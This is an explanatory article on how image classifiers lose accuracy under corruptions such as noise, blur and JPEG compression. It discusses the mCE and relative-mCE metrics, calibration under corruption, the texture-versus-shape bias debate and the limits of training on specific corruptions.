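Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of error rates would depend heavily on the hardest ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

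$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. An mCE of 80 therefore does not mean that the network gets 80% of the images wrong. It means that its error rates average 80% of AlexNet's.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate on all images, clean ones included. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error first, so it compares how much each network gets worse:

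$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

JPEG compression shows how far the two measures can disagree. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet gets 60.7% of the compressed images wrong. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, has a corruption error of 77, so its error rate is about 0.77 × 60.7% = 46.7%. On clean images the two networks get 43.5% and 23.9% wrong. The relative score is then

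$$\frac{46.7-23.9}{60.7-43.5}=\frac{22.8}{17.2}\approx 1.33$$

or 132 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's own table, which avoids the rounding. ResNet-50 makes about a quarter fewer mistakes than AlexNet on compressed images, yet compression adds about a third more mistakes to its total than to AlexNet's. Other corruptions give a different picture:

| Corruption | AlexNet's error | ResNet-50's error (calculated) | ResNet-50's CE | ResNet-50's relative CE |
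|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32.2% | 57 | 62 |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54.1% | 66 | 79 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3% | 76.6% | 83 | 107 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 46.7% | 77 | 132 |
| Elastic transformation | 64.6% | 54.9% | 85 | 146 |

### From AlexNet to ResNet-50

Between 2012 and 2015, better network designs nearly halved the error on clean ImageNet images. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked whether these networks had also become more robust, and the answer depended on the measure:

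| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while the relative mCE rose with the VGG networks and then came back to about where it started. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that greater accuracy in general explained most of the improvement on corrupted images, and that robustness "in itself has barely changed". (Some later and larger designs in the same paper scored well below 100 on both measures.)

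That conclusion depends on measuring losses in percentage points. Multiplying each corruption error by AlexNet's error gives the plain error rates, which average about 79% for AlexNet and 61% for ResNet-50. AlexNet therefore loses 35 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 37, so their relative scores are close. But AlexNet's accuracy on clean images was only 56.5%. It keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 keeps about 51%. By this measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust, even after accounting for its higher clean accuracy.

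A poor network can also score well on relative mCE. One that guessed at random among the 1,000 classes would get 99.9% of images wrong with or without corruption, so its relative mCE would be zero. In a less extreme case, Dünkel and colleagues applied the same two formulas to generated images. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 91% accuracy to 72% at the greatest strength, while a ResNet-50 from CLIP, trained on images paired with captions, fell from 81% to 67%. The CLIP network had the better relative score, 0.587 against 0.945, but the worse mCE, 0.715 against 0.485 (on a scale where AlexNet scores 1). The ordinary network was more accurate at every strength tested.

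### The rise from 22% to 64%

The rise from 22% to 64%, which the AugMix paper attributes to Hendrycks and Dietterich, is in plain error rate, not in either of these measures. An mCE of 64 would mean 64% of AlexNet's error, or a plain error of roughly 50%.

The AugMix paper does not name the network, and the published tables only roughly match the two figures. By the calculation above, the error of the ResNet-50 in the 2019 paper rises from 23.9% to about 61%. The AugMix paper's own standard ResNet-50 has the same clean error and an mCE of 80.6, which corresponds to an error of about 64% on corrupted images. The second figure matches this network, but the first is slightly lower than the clean error of either network. Both networks still show the right size of increase, about 40 percentage points.

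A small difference in mCE between papers may mean little. The two ResNet-50s have the same design and the same clean error, but their mCE differs by 3.9 points.

Scores have since fallen considerably. *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, a public leaderboard, lists an mCE of 28.2 for DINOv2, a large 2023 network trained on extra data. That corresponds to a plain error of roughly 22%, about the same as ResNet-50's error on clean images. The training rule allows extra data, but a large image collection may contain fog, blur and compression, so it's less certain that these corruptions are new to such a network.

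### Why users may not notice the drop

Researchers can tell when a network's accuracy has fallen because they have the correct labels, but a user of a deployed classifier usually has only its predictions and their confidence. The classifier converts its class scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and reports the largest as its confidence. If a classifier is calibrated, predictions with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A clinic using a calibrated classifier could send every case below 80% confidence to a doctor and estimate how many of the remaining predictions are wrong.

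The usual measure of how far a classifier falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the $n$ predictions into groups $B_b$ with similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_b)-\text{confidence}(B_b)\big|$$

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 types of corruption at five severities. Calibration got worse as severity increased, whichever method they used to estimate confidence. The medians and upper quartiles below are taken over all the corrupted versions of each dataset:

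| Method | CIFAR-10, median ECE | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median ECE | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for poor calibration. It divides all the class scores by a single number, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. Developers choose that number using clean validation images, so it works well on clean or slightly corrupted images but is too small once corruption makes the network more overconfident.

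An ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained from different random initial weights. To test whether ensembles do better simply because they have more weights in total, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks. This did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium to strong corruption. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble, though running five takes about five times as much computation as running one.

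The AugMix paper found the same problem in standard networks. It used a slightly different measure, the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives more weight to large ones. For standard training, averaged over four network designs, Hendrycks and colleagues report:

- a rise in classification error from 5.4% on CIFAR-10 to 29.0% on CIFAR-10-C
- a rise in calibration error from 5.7% to 23.0%

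Good calibration on clean images does not guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. Networks trained with Mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels, had a calibration error of 13.9% on CIFAR-10, far worse than standard training, but only 11.4% on CIFAR-10-C, half the standard figure. This is probably because blended labels make a network less confident on all images, which would worsen calibration on clean images, where the network is usually right, but improve it on corrupted ones.

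A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. One that spread its probability evenly over all classes would be well calibrated but almost always wrong. The AugMix paper reports that on ImageNet-C, calibration error with ensembles and AugMix stayed nearly steady as severity increased, even though the networks made more mistakes. Users would still get many wrong answers, but the confidence values would give some warning of them.

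### How the AlexNet baseline affects the scores

Any baseline puts the corruptions on a common scale, but the choice of baseline also determines how much each corruption counts toward mCE, so it can change the ranking of networks. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, including an imaginary network that is always wrong. With that baseline, mCE would be a plain average of error rates.

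AlexNet's error is 56.5% on brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore adds 1/56.5 to the sum of corruption errors, 1.6 times as much as the 1/92.3 that a point on impulse noise adds. Suppose network A's error is 10 points lower than AlexNet's on brightness, network B's is 15 points lower on impulse noise, and both otherwise match AlexNet. Network B makes fewer mistakes in total, but A has the lower mCE because 10/56.5 is larger than 15/92.3.

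The relative measure is even more sensitive because it divides by AlexNet's *increase* in error, which is 48.8 points for impulse noise but only 17.2 for JPEG compression and 13.0 for brightness. Dividing by a small increase can produce a very large score. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative score of 229 on JPEG compression, which raises its relative mCE from 110 to 117.9. Without elastic transformation and JPEG compression, ResNet-50's relative mCE would fall from 105.0 to 99.8, slightly better than AlexNet's. The 2019 result therefore supports the claim that ResNet-50 and AlexNet lose a similar number of points, but not any claim about which loses more.

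AugMix avoids the issue on CIFAR-10-C by averaging error rates over all 15 corruptions without dividing by a baseline. As a result, hard corruptions have more influence on the average.

### Extra compression in the stored images

The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the Gaussian noise set is corrupted by both noise and a little compression, as Hendrycks and Dietterich acknowledge.

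Ford and colleagues applied the same corruptions in memory, without saving the images as JPEGs, and the networks did better than on the released files. The changes made by JPEG compression are hard to see, but for several corruptions they were enough to lower accuracy. Because of this result, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the "in memory" and "on disk" versions of a corruption as separate tests. CIFAR-10-C does not have this compression problem because its files store the exact pixel values.

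A training method that mainly helps with compression could therefore appear to help with noise or blur as well. Ford and colleagues allowed for this when they credited one training method with moderate gains on all the corruptions, "at least" on the released files. But random noise and fog differ each time a program generates them. The dataset's instructions, reproduced by the online index Ecosyste.ms, strongly recommend the stored images so that everyone gets the same test. Scores from stored and newly generated images are both usable, but they should not appear in the same comparison.

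### Severity and averages

Corruption error gives all five severities equal weight, including the strongest, at which the object may no longer be recognizable. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of adjusting a network's internal representation of an image, leaves out severity 5 because the object is often too obscured to classify. If nobody can classify some of the images, a perfect score is impossible, and mCE does not show what the best achievable score would be. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the classifiers of their time "decidedly subhuman", but mCE does not compare classifiers with people.

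Averaging over severities also discards information that a developer may need. Dünkel and colleagues tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a modern convolutional network, and DeiT3-Base, a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to each other. Both averaged 87% accuracy over all the generated changes and strengths. ConvNeXt-Tiny was slightly ahead with no change applied, 92% to 91%, but DeiT3-Base was ahead at the greatest strength, 79% to 77%. The better choice therefore depends on how often strong changes occur where the network will be used.

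Dünkel and colleagues recorded each image's failure point, the lowest corruption strength at which a network misclassifies it. Failures built up gradually when they added snow, but many came at about the same strength when they turned photographs into cartoons. They suggest that some of the cartoon failures may occur because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class. A network that gives this label has recognised something that is really in the picture, but the test counts the answer as an error.

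An image generator may change other things along with the snow or the drawing style, so Dünkel and colleagues caution that the intended change does not always explain a classifier's failure on a generated image. But they found that rankings can change with severity on ImageNet-C too, when they tested its contrast corruption at seven severities. They recommend publishing accuracy at each severity instead of a single average.

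## Reliance on image cues that corruptions destroy

The main explanation for why corruptions lower a network's accuracy concerns cues. A cue is a property of the image that helps to predict the label, such as a cat's outline or the texture of its fur. The explanation has four steps:

1. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so it strengthens the network's response to any cue that predicts their labels.
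2. Clean photographs contain several such cues, and a few of them are enough to classify most pictures correctly.
3. The training images are clean, so a cue that would survive noise or fog lowers the loss no more than an equally predictive one that would not.
4. A corruption then destroys a cue that the network depends on, and accuracy falls even if other cues in the picture are intact.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) write in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that perhaps the simplest explanation for networks' lack of robustness is that "there is no reason for them to be robust".

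### An invented classifier with two cues

Suppose a network can use texture and shape to tell cats from dogs, which are equally common. Texture indicates the right animal in 95% of clean images but only 50% of corrupted ones, which is no better than chance. Shape indicates the right animal in 85% of images, clean or corrupted. The two cues err independently.

| Rule | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images |
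|---|---|---|
| Follow texture | 95% | 50% |
| Follow shape | 85% | 85% |

Using both cues doesn't help on clean images. They disagree in 18.5% of those images, and texture is then right in

$$\frac{0.95\times0.15}{0.95\times0.15+0.05\times0.85}\approx 77\%$$

of cases. The most accurate rule therefore follows texture whenever the cues disagree, so it gives the same answers as texture alone. The network may have learned the shape cue perfectly well, but shape never changes a prediction. On corrupted images, this rule is right half the time, although the shape cue would still have given 85%.

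A few corrupted training images would not change the rule. If they make up a share $r$ of the training set, texture is right in $95-45r$ percent of training images, which drops below 85 percent only when $r$ exceeds about 22 percent. A network that could also detect corruption would do better by following texture on clean images and shape on corrupted ones.

Real networks combine many cues, and most corruptions weaken a cue without erasing it. The explanation applies to these networks only if fragile cues are enough to classify clean photographs and the networks depend on those cues. Clear evidence shows that fragile cues are enough, but researchers still dispute which cues real networks depend on.

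### How little of an image is enough

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use small squares of the image. BagNets add up the evidence from these squares but cannot use the way distant parts fit together. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared them with an ordinary ResNet-50, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

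| Network | Size of square | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | No limit | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The images are 224 pixels wide, so a 9-by-9 square covers less than 0.2% of one. For the last column, the researchers trained and tested the networks on pictures redrawn in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which replaces an object's texture but mostly keeps its overall shape. The BagNets lost far more accuracy there than ResNet-50, so they must have relied heavily on local texture in ordinary photographs.

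Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad changes in colour and brightness, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Yin and colleagues filtered out most of the frequencies in ImageNet pictures, then trained and tested networks on the filtered versions. With only low frequencies, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy was still above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. With only high frequencies, accuracy was about 50%, although the remaining detail was so hard for people to see that the team had to rescale the pixel values to display it.

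Noise hides fine detail of this kind and blur removes it, whereas fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low frequencies. But the networks in both experiments had to use whatever information was left in the images. The results therefore show that these cues predict the label, but not that an ordinary network depends on them when it has the whole photograph.

### Shortcut learning

Geirhos and colleagues describe reliance on texture as a possible "shortcut", a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails when conditions change. If textures are enough to classify the training images, a network need not learn anything else. The term became common after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Geirhos and a partly different group.

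Yin and colleagues cite an extreme example from earlier research, in which the position of a single pixel added to each picture of a handwritten digit revealed the correct answer. A network trained on these pictures does badly when the pixel is removed. The pneumonia network could use a similar shortcut based on which hospital an X-ray came from.

Fur texture is part of what makes an animal a cat, whereas the added pixel has nothing to do with the digit and the hospital is not a symptom. A network that uses texture has therefore learned something true about cats, but image corruptions easily damage that cue.

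### The cue-conflict experiment

To find out which cues ordinary networks use, Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture from photographs of objects by turning them into silhouettes and line drawings. Networks recognised these much less often than people did, but this may have been simply because the images looked so different from the photographs the networks were trained on. The team therefore made more natural-looking images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin.

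The team used style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of an image until a neural network's internal values match the layout of one picture and the texture statistics of another. The layouts came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle and car. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. The animal pictures were usually close-ups of skin or fur, and the pictures of manufactured objects showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. The team kept only source pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They made five images for each pairing of shape and texture categories, 1,280 in all, and excluded the 80 with matching categories from the analysis.

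Ten people classified these images in a dark cabin. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200 milliseconds and then a noise pattern for 200 milliseconds, which limited further visual processing. They then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The researchers asked them which category they saw, without saying whether to judge by shape or texture. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers converted their ImageNet classes to the 16 categories.

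The score, called shape bias, is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. People chose the shape in 95.9% of the counted answers and ResNet-50 in 22.1%. The other networks also followed texture more often than shape, with a shape bias of 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

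Control experiments mostly supported the result. Ten other people still often chose the shape when the researchers told them to ignore it and answer by texture. A network trained on Open Images, a different photo collection, had a texture bias similar to that of one trained on ImageNet. The difference between people and networks was smaller when the researchers filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture instead of using style transfer, though the researchers found these images harder to interpret.

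Geirhos and colleagues argue that networks are fragile because they rely on texture, which rain, snow and noise easily distort, while an object's shape stays fairly stable. Their data support this only in part. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylized pictures had a shape bias of 81%, but its mCE on ImageNet-C was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Corruption lowered its accuracy by fewer points, roughly 21 instead of 37, but only because its clean accuracy was lower, 60.2% instead of 76.1%. Shape is also not a durable cue under every corruption, since this network did worse than the ordinary one on three of the four kinds of blur, perhaps because it relied on sharp edges.

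### The effect of training data and cropping

Training on stylized pictures changed the bias, which suggested that the training data had caused it. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested whether convolutional networks have any general difficulty with shape. One of their datasets used Navon figures, in which small copies of one letter form a large letter, so the "shape" and the "texture" are both letters and differ only in size. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

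The researchers traced much of the bias to cropping. In standard ImageNet training, the network sees a randomly chosen part of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. A small crop often cuts off the object's outline but still shows its texture, which makes shape a less reliable cue. When the team trained ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Altering the colours of the training images, blurring them and adding noise raised it further. Each row below adds to the changes in the row above:

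| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour changes, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Stronger changes, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

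Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.5 points as shape bias rose, much as the hypothetical classifier would lose accuracy on clean images by relying on shape. Some of the drop may instead come from the larger crops, which give the network less varied training images.

Network design had a smaller effect. Replacing every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation vision transformers use to relate parts of an image, lowered shape bias only slightly, from 23.2% to 20.2%.

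Hermann and colleagues also tested whether texture-biased networks contain information about shape that they don't use. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to identify the shape or texture of cue-conflict images from the values in an inner layer. At the end of ResNet-50's convolutional layers, the classifier identified the shape in 66.2% of images and the texture in 80.9%. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. For AlexNet, the figures were 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. Classifiers trained on later layers identified shape less accurately. The networks therefore compute a good deal about shape, but it has little influence on their answers, as with the unused shape cue in the invented classifier.

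### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the original conclusion and criticise the experiment on three grounds:

- The "texture" in the conflict images also contains colour and pieces of outline, so an answer that matches it may depend on either of those.
- Style transfer puts the texture in the background as well as on the object, which gives it more of the image than the shape has.
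- People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have led them towards shape.

Their own experiment has no conflicting cues. It damages one cue and measures how much accuracy remains. They used 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, and to disrupt local shape they used a 6-by-6 grid, which breaks up parts such as eyes and wheels. To reduce texture they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. To remove colour they converted the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people classified the same images using buttons with written names. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photographs:

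| Cue reduced | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this reliance. Their figures depend partly on how they scored answers. They counted an answer only if the network gave it a probability above 50%. When they instead took the most probable category, the basic ResNet-50 scored 36% rather than 28% on the 6-by-6 shuffle.

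The same table shows that texture matters more to the basic ResNet-50 than to people. The model lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed the texture away, while people lost about 2%. Texture was also less important in this task than it is in ImageNet. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and telling a dog from a truck does not require seeing fur, whereas ImageNet also requires telling many breeds of dog apart. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, accuracy averaged 62% of the original after smoothing and 24% after the 6-by-6 shuffle, so losing texture reduced accuracy substantially, though losing local shape reduced it more.

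No image filter isolates a cue perfectly. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing leaves some texture behind, and that shuffling pieces of an image adds artificial borders between them that could themselves lower accuracy. The importance of each cue also depends on the images. Their networks trained on medical pictures relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite pictures relied more on texture.

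### What the experiments measure

Images with conflicting cues show which cue a network follows, while removing a cue shows how much the network's accuracy depends on it. A network could follow texture in every conflict and still do well without texture by using shape whenever texture was missing. The results of Geirhos's and Burgert's teams are therefore compatible, even though their papers' titles contradict each other.

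Blur mostly removes detail, as Burgert's filter does. Noise also adds false detail, so a noisy image is more like a conflict image, and Hermann and colleagues used types of corruption as the "textures" in one of their datasets. A network that copes with missing detail may still fail when false detail is added.

The shape-bias score also has weaknesses. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that it ignores accuracy, so a network can score high by naming the shape in a few images and giving nonsense answers for the rest. In Hermann's table, 40% of the standard network's answers match neither cue and so do not affect its score. Many of the images are also unclear even to people, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues' *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026). They asked 88 people to identify the shape or texture and measured agreement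 with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement with 6,000 images, each showing only one cue. Half the classes are recognisable by shape, such as hourglasses, and half by texture, such as brain coral. A network's score for each cue depends on how high it ranks the correct class among all its possible answers. A ResNet-50's texture preference, its texture score divided by the sum of the two scores, was 0.49 on these images, against 0.77 on the original conflict images. But the researchers chose classes whose shape or texture is especially distinctive, so the result shows that ResNet-50 recognises clear shapes about as well as clear textures, not which cue it would follow in a photograph that has both.

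These experiments support the claim that basic ImageNet training makes convolutional networks depend much more than people do on local detail, including texture and small parts of objects. They undermine the broader claim that these networks are texture classifiers by nature. Dependence on local detail is enough for the fragile-cue explanation, because noise and blur damage both texture and small object parts.

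Developers should not always try to suppress texture cues. Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, compared a standard network with a version whose filters were spread over a wider area to favour shape. They retrained only the last layer of each for several new tasks. The shape-biased network was 3.1 points more accurate on sketches but 26.5 points less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% compared with 71.5%).

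### How the damage grows inside the network

The experiments above compare a network's inputs with its answers. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, measured what corruption does between the two, layer by layer, in ResNet-18. They use "feature" for the output of a single filter and compare its change with the change in the image:

$$D=\frac{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert}$$

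Here $x$ is the clean image, $h(x)$ is the corrupted one, and $z$ and $\hat z$ are the filter's respective outputs. A feature counts as robust if $D$ is below a chosen threshold. The share of robust features was high after the network's first stage, lower after the fifth and lower again after the ninth. Gaussian noise, fog and the other corruptions the team examined all produced this pattern.

This growth can occur even if large-scale shape survives corruption, because later layers, which respond to larger areas of the image, build their features from earlier ones. If a network recognises a large object by combining many small details, damage to those details affects the later features too. Some of the growth may also come from normalisation layers, which rescale values using averages from clean training images.

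To test whether the early features matter, Yang and colleagues divided the filters in the first stage into a more stable and a less stable half. They switched off one half at a time and retrained only the final linear layer on clean images. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy was smaller for all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C when the stable half was left on. A small gap does not show that the stable filters are useful, because a filter that hardly responds to anything is also stable, and the definition of a robust feature does not require usefulness.

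The team's training method, based on this finding, gives more direct evidence. Early in training, it keeps the most stable filters in one part of the network and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of them. Applying it to the first stage raised ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 34.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 69.2% to 68.6%. Applying it after the ninth stage lowered ImageNet-C accuracy to 30.6%. Protecting the early features therefore helps more than intervening later, but it narrows the 36-point gap between clean and ImageNet-C accuracy by only about 2.5 points.

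## Why training on one corruption often fails on another

If networks fail on corrupted images because the corruption destroys cues they depend on, training them on corrupted images should help. Fragile cues then predict the training labels less well, so the network relies more on sturdier ones. In 2026 Yang and colleagues still describe data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images, as a dominant approach to corruption robustness. In early tests, training on corrupted images worked very well on the corruption in the training set but much less reliably on others.

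### Training on blurred photographs

A network might misclassify blurred photographs because blur has removed the necessary information, because the network's design cannot use what remains, or simply because it never trained on blurred images. Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, tested these explanations on VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it, which means that they continued its training, for three passes through the data with blurred images included. To imitate a lens out of focus they averaged the pixels within a disk. For a moving object they averaged along a straight line, and for a shaking camera along a random curve. The table counts an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's top five:

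| Test images | Original network | Trained on sharp and defocused images | Trained only on strongly defocused images | Trained on sharp images and camera shake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% | 16.1% | 90.6% |
| Strong defocus | 61.0% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 82.4% |
| Camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% | 60.5% | 88.8% |
| Horizontal motion | 83.3% | 80.7% | 28.0% | 88.5% |

Training on a mixture of sharp and defocused images restored most of the accuracy lost to defocus, so the defocused images still contained useful information and the network architecture could use it. Accuracy depends heavily on how well the training images match the test images. The network trained only on strongly blurred images misclassified 84% of sharp photographs, although sharp photographs contain more information than blurred ones.

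Training on defocus improved accuracy on camera shake, and vice versa. But training on defocus slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion. Vasiljevic and colleagues suggest this happened because defocus removes detail equally in all directions, while horizontal motion removes it in only one. The camera-shake training images were more varied, since they came from 10,000 random paths, and training on them helped with every blur in the table.

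They also tried sharpening the blurred images before giving them to the original network. Even when they knew the exact blur, this did no better than fine-tuning (87.0% against 87.2% on a subset of the images), and it took about four minutes per image.

### Noise, blur and human viewers

Noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it, so a network that has adapted to one may gain nothing on the other. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, tested this by fine-tuning VGG-16 on noisy images, on blurred images or on both, always with clean images as half of each batch. Their score is roughly the average accuracy over all strengths of a distortion. These are the results for 50 ImageNet classes:

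| Training images, besides clean ones | Score on noise | Score on blur |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Noisy | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Blurred | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Noisy and blurred | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Training on noisy images barely helped with blurred ones, and vice versa. A single network trained on both nearly matched the two specialists, each trained on one kind of corruption. Dodge and Karam did a little better still (0.78 and 0.68) by running three specialists, for clean, noisy and blurred images, and training a small extra network to set the weight of each one for a given image. This method requires a specialist for each kind of corruption, so it is little use against one that nobody foresaw.

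*A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) compared fine-tuned networks with people. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers studied photographs of ten dog breeds and then named the breed in noisy or blurred pictures. The researchers excluded one worker, who had scored 8% on clean pictures. Fine-tuning on noise or blur made three networks more accurate on that distortion, but people were still far more accurate. The test favored people, who could look back at the example photographs while answering. The networks had only 25 training photographs per breed, though they had already trained on ImageNet.

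### Twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials

A larger laboratory study reversed that result, but only for distortions in the training set. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, collected 82,880 trials from people who sorted pictures into 16 categories. They used the same procedure as the later cue-conflict experiment. Three networks with ordinary ImageNet training classified pictures with the same 12 distortions:

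| Advantage of people over the networks | Distortions |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Removing colour; replacing each colour with its opposite |
| Small | Lowering contrast; shifting the wave patterns in the image at random (phase noise); giving all images the same average strength at each frequency (power equalisation) |
| Larger | Uniform noise; removing high frequencies; removing low frequencies; rotation; three "eidolon" distortions, which scramble the picture and differ in how much local structure they keep |

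As the distortions became stronger, people kept spreading their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, while the networks' answers became concentrated in a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle.

The team then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch. They trained eight networks on a different manipulation each: greyscale, low contrast, low-pass filtering, high-pass filtering, phase noise, rotation, uniform noise or salt-and-pepper noise. They trained a ninth on ordinary colour images. Uniform noise adds a random amount, within fixed limits, to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white.

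Each network trained on one distortion beat people by a wide margin on that distortion, so neither the networks' design nor the training procedure prevented them from recognising heavily distorted objects. These networks improved slightly on a few other distortions and got worse on several. The most striking failure was between the two kinds of noise. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at about chance level (6.25%) on uniform noise, and training on uniform noise was equally useless for salt-and-pepper noise. The study has no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparison suggested that people find the two about equally hard.

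Geirhos and colleagues next trained networks on uniform noise plus one other distortion. These networks did better on both, and on a few distortions they had not trained on, but they had also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained on uniform noise alone also improved with the longer training, so the second distortion may have contributed little.

The last two networks were each trained on eight of the nine image types, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Each was accurate on the eight types in its training data but scored 11–14% on the noise it had not seen. A network trained only on that noise scored over 70% on the same images.

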